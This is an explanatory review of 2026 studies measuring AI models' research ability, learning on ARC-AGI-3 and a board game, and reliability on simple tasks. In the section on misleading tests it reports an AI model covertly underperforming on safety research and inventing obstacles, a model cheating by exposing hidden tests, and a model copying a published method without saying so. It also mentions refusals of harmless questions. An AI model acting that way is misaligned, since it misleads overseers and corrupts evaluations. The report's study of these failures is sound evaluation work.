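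InnovationEval sets a high bar, though. It compares the models with SDPO, a method that worked well enough to publish, and Epoch AI did not ask human researchers to invent an equally good one with the same budget. Most of them would probably fail too. InnovationEval shows that two models did not match one successful human invention, but it can't show whether they are better or worse than a typical researcher at inventing methods.

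### Judging which work is worth doing

Researchers have to choose which projects to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models make this choice, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark includes only pairs where they strongly preferred one proposal. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's result is about ten points, so it may have done little better than guessing.

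TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) addressed this by running every proposal. Six models each read seven new papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked them. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments.

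AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Of all the experiments, 44% matched a list of obvious follow-ups. The models' first choices were the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would be. But Kanke found no evidence that choosing by the models' rankings was better than running whichever experiment the model had written down first.

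Kanke's results depend heavily on AI judgement, and two of the three auditors were also among the models under test. Kanke compared the models' choices with those of simple rules and other AI judges rather than those of human researchers, who might not rank their own ideas any better. Each experiment ran for at most 45 minutes on one chip, so an idea that needed longer to show its value would have looked poor.

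METR included two tasks of this kind in its November 2026 tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar was presumably lower than being useful to METR. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

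Designing an evaluation is real AI research, and METR's staff are a demanding audience who know what they need. Scoring philosophical arguments is further from the work of an AI company, but it tests whether a model can recognise good reasoning when no program can check it. Both tasks depend on the opinions of a fairly small group. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

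### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents whole research projects. They obtained the main research questions of two papers that were under review for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 one of the questions, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for chips, and internet access, and asked it to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. In this method, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have the advantage of having spent months on the same question.

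The authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality got better marks, 3 and 2 out of 4, and the agents' first ideas were close to the directions the human authors had taken. The problems came afterwards:

- The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then abandoned the ideas and presented the weak negative results as findings.
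- They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach after that.
- They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without once getting an acceptance, and responded mostly by adding caveats.
- They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the money for the model unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

To check whether their own software had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the projects using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's harness. Nearly all of the same failures appeared.

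Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for taking a side in the debate about AI improving itself, and say they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Those collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had ideas and got stuck on the wrong ones. However, the scores were so low that a more sympathetic reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too.

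AI-written papers have done better in blind peer review. In 2025, one of three papers from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. But peer review is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will be accepted.

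### Progress inside the AI companies

None of these tests measures how much AI speeds up a whole company. METR studied this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the study for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and took no payment. METR also saw data on training, staffing and unreleased models.

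METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

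The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is not real.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check most of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying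 that it could help other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

A doubling of progress would require a much larger boost to researchers, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument can be put in three steps:

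1. Models improve because of better methods and because of more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work, L, and computing power for experiments, K. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to L^½ × K^½. If K does not change, tripling the rate takes nine times as much work.
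3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that it is now about tenfold.

The answer is very sensitive to the exponents. If the exponent on L were 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of discovery would take about five times as much work rather than nine. Cotra notes that the tenfold guess is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelve times, but such reports are weak support. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, the way it framed the questions, and the difficulty of answering such surveys accurately.

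OpenAI has reported mixed evidence. In July 2026, it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that this does not appear in the models' 81-page system card. In November, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

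Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant acceleration. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). DeepMind attributed the unusually good score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

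The two DeepMind statements may describe different periods, and an interview is a less rigorous source than a company report. Both statements could also be true of the same period. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep a steady pace. AI could then account for a large share of the gains without progress visibly speeding up.

### Whether quick feedback explains the results

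One popular explanation for these mixed results is that models lead where feedback is quick and trail where it is slow or absent. Most of the studies fit this pattern:

| Test | Main or best model | Is there a score to raise? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes, usually within ten minutes | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
| InnovationEval (Owen and Bye) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, after a training run | 15% of a human method's gain |
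| TASTE (Baig and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5 | No | 60% agreement, against 77% for people |
| METR's evaluation design | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | "Borderline above the bar" |
| Shadow evaluations (Kirgis and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | No | Both papers rejected |

These tests differ in many other ways, so the best evidence comes from changing the feedback on the same task. Jaffe and Sherburn did this for four of their problems by hiding the score and the scoring program. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant. The human experts had the scores throughout and might have done just as much worse without them. The experiment suggests that models depend on feedback, but not that they depend on it more than people do.

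A second clue comes from asking models to predict the result of an experiment without running it. The newest models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. At the current rate of improvement, models would not close 90% of it until about 2030. Their efficiency in using experiments has grown much faster. Predicting poorly matters less when feedback is quick, so models may be getting better mainly at learning from results and less at predicting them.

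Feedback during a model's training may matter more than feedback during the test. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than experts. Models also choose between two ideas in TASTE, where they do worse than experts. Models get no feedback while choosing in either task, but there are many published results showing which methods scored better on benchmarks and few records of which safety proposals were worth pursuing.

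Results on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark, support the same conclusion. Its tasks are scored automatically, but Epoch AI found no acceleration in models' progress on it, possibly because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on its setup, which gives models no external tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data, too little to be sure.

InnovationEval is the clearest counterexample to the simple version of the explanation. The models had a score to improve and a large budget, but they made almost no progress. They seem to have failed because they needed a method that differed from the ones they knew. Feedback helps an agent choose among the ideas it tries, but more feedback will not help if it never tries a good one.

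Differences in model age also explain part of the contrast between winning at TasteVal and failing at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, slightly below the experts. Nobody has yet reported a shadow evaluation of Opus 5.5, which might do better. The ideas in the rejected papers were reasonable, and some of the failures, such as leaving most of the budget unspent, look easier to fix than a lack of ideas.

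Anthropic can therefore be moving twice as fast even if no model can run a good project alone. People choose the direction, and agents do much of the work that gives quick results. Kanke cites a METR assessment from earlier in 2026 that found no sign of agents choosing the research direction or deciding how to spend money at any of four leading AI companies. METR's measure of acceleration also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, where this arrangement should help most.

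The main disagreement is over how far such an arrangement can go. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid gains in easily measured things, such as efficiency, but doubt that these gains will lead to broad self-improvement. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly as models take over more of the work. Evidence about bottlenecks at Anthropic would help settle this, but it is redacted.

### How these tests can mislead

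A model that already knows the answer can appear to have discovered it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score on InnovationEval, but it was newer than the SDPO paper and based its method on a partial copy of SDPO. It also searched the starting code for SDPO's name. Astra's write-up did not mention SDPO, so a reader relying on it would have credited Astra with inventing the method. As models' training data become more recent, Epoch AI will have to keep finding newer papers to use as targets.

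Small budgets can make models look worse than they are. An expert's run on TasteVal cost about 30 times as much as one by Opus 5.5, and nobody knows what the model would have achieved with the same budget. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by 38% and its cost by 53%, but the confidence interval for the efficiency gain included zero. AI companies can spend far more on their own models than outside researchers can. But a larger budget only helps if the agent uses it, and the agents in the shadow evaluations left budget unused.

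People's choices in setting up a test can make models look more independent than they are. TasteVal used problems selected for clean, fast scoring on a single chip. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents questions that experts had already judged worth months of work. In both cases, people had done a valuable part of the research before the test began. rTaste left more of the choice to the models, but they still started from a published paper.

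Cheating can also inflate scores. METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, which included submitting code that exposed the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. By contrast, Jaffe and Sherburn's auditor found no cheating in the newest models' final submissions on TasteVal, which they attribute partly to careful instructions and task design. The same model might therefore cheat on one test but not on another.

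The opposite problem is a model that does less than it can. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it drop working solutions and make up obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, but only about 10% when it presented the work as safety research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no such gap. Astra's drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find its exact cause.

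An open refusal is much easier to deal with than a hidden lack of effort, which evaluators will record as a lack of ability. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the TasteVal problems, so Jaffe and Sherburn left that problem out of their scores and checked that this made little difference. Comparing the same task under different descriptions, as OpenAI did, can reveal a hidden lack of effort, but only if the evaluator guesses which description affects the model's effort.

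## Testing whether models learn what they were not trained for

Models do best on the kinds of task they have practised in training. Skill at a familiar task can look the same as the ability to learn a new one until the task changes. Suppose two tax advisers answer every question about this year's rules correctly, one from memory and the other by reading the law and working out how it applies. If the rules change overnight, only the second can still give good advice.

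Many researchers think the ability to learn makes intelligence general, because nobody can train a system in advance for every task it will meet. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills rests on this idea, and so do the tests of the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. In April 2026 the foundation argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that models reasoned well only in fields where they had both broad knowledge and exact feedback, while human reasoning is not limited by knowledge of a field. That contrast is too sharp, since an excellent physicist may reason badly about contract law. But most people can learn an unfamiliar game in a few minutes, and at the time frontier models could not.

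Tasks that are really new to a model have become hard to find. The foundation's two earlier benchmarks used puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. While solving one of these puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote in its reasoning that the number 3 meant green, although the prompt didn't give the colour code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data.

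### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games that the foundation's designers made for it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can collide. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning involves.

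The game ka59 shows what this demands. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models played it in spring 2026:

1. The first level shows two characters and two target outlines. The player has to discover that it can switch between the characters, and that they belong in the outlines.
2. Claude Opus 4.7 decided that a click teleports the active character. This was wrong, but the level was forgiving and the model finished it in 37 actions.
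3. The second level requires the player to match shapes and push things. Opus 4.7 had by then turned its mistake into a rule, to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. It scored 2% on the game.
4. GPT-5.5 correctly identified the outlines and the second character, but never settled on a plan.

Opus 4.7 seemed to have learned something by the end of the first level, and its error became clear only in a level with new demands. In other games, both models mistook what they saw for a familiar game, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules.

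To find out how well people do, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs:

score for a level = (h / a)²

- h is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level.
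- a is the number of actions the model took.

A model that takes twice as many actions as h therefore scores 25% on that level, and one that does not finish the level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total. Beating h on a level earns a little extra credit, but the score for a game cannot exceed 100%.

When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, it announced that humans could solve 100% of the games and that frontier models scored below 1%. *momom2's shortform*, on LessWrong, called this comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measure to produce a striking result. The criticism is partly right, because "100%" means that at least two people in ten finished each game, and the standard for a full score comes only from people who succeeded. OpenAI later estimated that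 the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Squaring also makes a model that is slightly slower than people look much worse.

But the scoring rule can't explain results below 1%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as h, so even a model that finished every level just within that limit would have scored 4%. The models of March 2026 left nearly all the levels unfinished.

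### From under 1% to a full score

Scores rose quickly in the second half of the year. Official scores come from private games, which are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
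| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Two November 2026 posts by Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, give the November scores on the standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Fable 5.2's 97.7% without naming the harness, which presumably keeps the model's reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also scored 99.1%, so three companies had models near the maximum by mid-November.

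Smaller models have done worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 had no trouble clicking and typing in office software but scored only 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a model can operate familiar programs well and still do very badly at a game it has to work out for itself.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra succeeded where earlier models got lost. Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation, which recorded where the objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. With the harness that kept its reasoning, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the median person who finished. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won.

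The score counts actions but not the reasoning between them, so Astra can reason at great length before each move without lowering its score. It needs less experience of a new game than people do, but it is not yet a cheaper way to solve one. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

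### Which harness is the fair test

Before replying, frontier models write reasoning that users don't see. On the standard harness, a model could read its earlier moves and visible replies at each turn, but not this reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen is a grid of 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 screens, barely more than the number of moves Opus 4.7 needed for the easy first level of ka59.

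OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out the game afresh at every move. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which replaces the older part of a long record with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Opus 5's 30.2%, which some coverage compared with Sol's 38.3%, came from the harder private games.

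The foundation had good reasons to use a minimal harness. People who know the games can build that knowledge into the harness. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the skill in the first game probably came from the harness's designers. A shared harness also lets the foundation compare companies' models under the same conditions.

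The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported Chollet's reply to OpenAI. He rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue", but thinks this is acceptable if the foundation reports the settings and the costs. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

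Astra's launch in September made the dispute more heated because OpenAI announced only the 99.9% score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including its own, had compared this score with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both on the standard harness. TNW also noted that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", and that Opus 5 had cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia.

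TNW's headline is overstated, though. Sol scored only 38.3% in July with very similar settings and easier games, so most of the difference between Sol and Astra must come from the models. OpenAI's settings also contain no knowledge of the games.

The harness that keeps the reasoning seems fairer for comparing models with people. The testers in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and a person who forgot every plan after each move would play badly too. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, and it tests whether a model writes down what it will need later. On that harness, Astra did better with its reasoning effort set to "none" (35.2%) than to "low" (17.5%), possibly because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. If so, much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from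 what Astra could remember rather than how well it could reason.

### Why a full score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it repeated this when Astra nearly achieved one. Its reason is that the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every game can be won, and nothing outside the grid matters. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* similarly objected in January 2025 that the puzzles in the first ARC benchmark have a very specific structure, each with a single correct solution. By contrast, a research question may have no good answer, and finding that out may take months.

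ARC Prize could be accused of moving the goalposts. It introduced *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, its data on human players, with the sentence "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human", and said the data showed that AGI had not arrived. Astra has since learned these games in fewer moves than most of the people who finished them. However, ARC Prize had earlier made a more careful claim, that as long as the gap between people and AI remained, "we do not have AGI". Under that claim, closing the gap is necessary for AGI but may not be sufficient. A game that takes people eight minutes tests only a small part of human learning.

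It is also uncertain how new the games were to Astra. The foundation warned that a developer could generate huge numbers of similar games and train a model on them. The differences between the public and private games make such training less useful but do not rule it out. Good results on an unrelated task that developers had little reason to train models for would be stronger evidence that models have become better at learning in general.

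### Notes, context and weights

A model that works out a game in a few hundred moves has learned something, but usually nothing in the model has changed. Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices, and an employee tells it that one supplier always writes dates with the month first. The agent could retain this in three ways:

- **Context.** The correction stays in the text that the model reads before each step. It is lost when the task ends or when the harness cuts the record.
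- **Notes.** The agent saves the correction in a file and reads the file next time. This works only if it writes the right thing and looks it up when it matters.
- **Weights.** Further training changes the numbers inside the model, so that it reads the dates correctly without being told.

Notes are easy to make, and people can read and correct them. They work well for facts and rules but may work poorly for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging when an invoice looks odd. Changing the model's weights could store such skills, but training on a narrow task can damage other abilities, and a company with millions of customers would need to keep a separate version of the model for each. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) warns that any system that learns well in use could acquire dangerous abilities after its developer has finished testing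 it.

Researchers have changed networks' weights during use on a small scale. One method, test-time training, adjusts a network's weights using the examples in the puzzle it is solving. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this method reached 53.5% on the private puzzles of the first ARC benchmark in 2024. In 2025 the winning team combined it with artificial practice puzzles and scored 24% on the second benchmark, using a network far smaller than a frontier model. These systems adapted to one type of puzzle, which is much easier than learning a job without forgetting everything else.

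Agents can also store what they learn as software. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra built a small set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. It used another to check its predictions against what happened. A program can hold a procedure too complicated for a note, and the agent can test whether it works.

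### Ten plays of a board game

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether agents improve with practice over a longer period. Agents repeatedly play the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, needs little spatial reasoning and takes a long time to master. An experienced person needs two to four hours for one play, so a standard run of ten plays would take them 20 to 40 hours, or about a week at a new job.

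An agent gets the rulebook and may keep notes. Its first eight plays are practice, and its score is its better result from the last two, out of 21 objectives. When the record grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, leaving the agent with only the summary and its notes from earlier plays.

Epoch AI published its first results on 1 July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 plays. They kept taking avoidable damage and tried few of the possible starting decks, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score. A guide written by an experienced player helped them achieve only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

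That finding no longer holds for the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which covers results up to early December, frontier models since GPT-6 Astra have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human. The comparison group was 13 people with varying gaming experience who played under similar conditions.

A model could still score high because it was already good at the game. To measure how much practice helped, Epoch AI also ran agents that got only two plays, both scored, and subtracted their result from the result after eight practice plays. In July, the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice than without in one setting, and other frontier models gained two to three. Five objectives are almost a quarter of the total, which is a large improvement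 for a model that can learn only through notes and summaries.

Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. This was a real discovery, since the best human player had used the same card and earlier models had held it without seeing its potential. But a benchmark that rewards finding one trick measures steady improvement poorly, so Epoch AI banned the card. The current scores for Astra and later models are from games without it.

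The evidence that agents can keep improving is weaker. Extending runs from 10 plays to 18 made little difference with the summer's models, though people can need dozens of plays to master the game. Epoch AI stopped these longer runs in September to save money. In July, an outside auditor found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditor suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wanted to measure whether they would do so unprompted. EBR-bench therefore probably underestimates what agents could learn with better software, but it is a reasonable guide to how they learn without it.

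These results bear on Brockman's view that it matters little whether memory is stored in notes or in the weights. Agents can now use notes to learn over about a week's worth of play, so the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for long-term memory storage looks too harsh for an agent like Opus 5.5. It is still unclear whether notes are enough for the skills a person builds over years in a profession.

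### Whether slow learning matters

Frontier models need far more examples than children do, and Joscha Bach bases his objection on this difference. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 73 million by the age of ten. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 100,000 times as many words.

Chen and colleagues reply in their *Nature* comment that slow learning does not lower the skill a system reaches. A violinist who took twenty years to become excellent plays no worse than one who took ten. This is a good answer to someone who says that a model cannot really do mathematics because it was trained on too much text, but it will not persuade anyone who accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence.

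The reply also assumes that there are always enough examples. If doctors have recorded only 30 cases of a rare disease, a system that needs 3,000 to learn to recognise it will never become good at it, however long it trains. Here slow learning does lower the skill the system reaches. Much of AI research is like this, since a new idea has few precedents and each large experiment is expensive.

Bach's objection is about how much data it takes to build a model, and Astra does very badly by that measure. But a system that needed an enormous amount of training data may still learn quickly afterwards. Children don't start from nothing either, because evolution has given them senses and expectations about the world that help them learn. ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a finished model needs in a new game, and Astra needed less than most of the successful human players. This matters more than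 training data to someone deciding whether to give a model an unfamiliar job. The main uncertainty is whether Astra's quick learning extends to work that is less tidy than a game.

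## Testing reliability in ordinary work

To get a full score on ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out each new game once. An employer also needs a model to do familiar work correctly every time. A model's best performance can be much better than what it does reliably, and most benchmarks measure something closer to its best performance.

Suppose a payroll clerk spends five minutes on each of 500 payslips a month, or about 42 hours in total. A model that prepares them with 98% accuracy will get about ten wrong. If nothing marks the wrong ones, somebody has to check all 500. At three minutes each, checking takes 25 hours, so the model saves only about two-fifths of the work even though 98% of its payslips are correct.

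The employer can stop checking once the errors cost less than the checks. If a check costs $2 and a wrong payslip costs $50 to correct, the two are equal at an error rate of 4% (2/50), so this model is already good enough. If each error costs $5,000, the rate has to be below 0.04%. To reach human level in a job, a model has to be about as dependable as the people who do the work now, who also make mistakes. Long tasks require even greater reliability because small errors accumulate over many steps, and METR's 80% time horizons are much shorter than its 50% ones.

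### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

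Kelly and colleagues at Google report the share of single answers that were right and a much stricter measure, the chance that a model gets all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. Suppose a model tries each question six times, always gets three of the questions right, and gets the fourth wrong once. On single answers it scores 23 out of 24, or 96%. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four tries at the fourth question leave out the wrong answer, so on the stricter measure it scores 33%.

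| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5, which beat the experts on TasteVal, was seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29 points behind on all 16. (About four of those 29 points came from refusals to answer harmless questions.)

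Roughly half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes. An employer can find the first kind in a trial. The second kind is harder to deal with, because a model that gets a question right five times out of six can pass it in the trial and then fail it at work.

Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models mostly misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning hardly helped on visual questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score on the stricter measure fell by only three points on these questions, compared with 42 points on mathematical and rule-following ones. In 40% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In an office, near misses like these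 can do more harm than absurd answers, because people are less likely to notice them.

The models compare better with people than the exam's name suggests. Four people attempted the original question in each group, with only pen and paper, and were right 90.8% of the time. The 12 highest-ranked models all did better than that on one try. Kelly and colleagues kept only groups whose original question at least three of the four people had solved, which favoured people. They had also chosen questions that at least one older model had failed, which probably made the exam harder for models.

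The human testers were not asked to answer repeatedly, but their results put an upper limit on how well they could have done. A person who is right 90.8% of the time on each question can be right on all 16 at most 90.8% of the time, and only about 21% of the time if their slips are independent (0.908^16). So if the reworded questions are as hard for people as the originals, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 92.4%, is at least about as reliable as the average tester. The testers may have been less careful than someone whose job depended on the answers, but the exam results are no evidence that the best model is below human level on simple questions.

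People and models make different errors, though. People did best on visual questions and worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. An employer who replaced a person with GPT-6.2 Astra might get fewer errors overall, but the existing checks would be designed to catch the errors people make.

### Work at Epoch AI

Most office work takes longer than a minute and has no single right answer. Epoch AI has tested models on work that its own staff regularly do. One employee, Anson Ho, started this by giving AI agents some of his own tasks, all of which they failed. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he proposed repeating such tests regularly, because benchmarks all seemed to be running into the same problems.

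Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026 the test had grown to six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI marked each result against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

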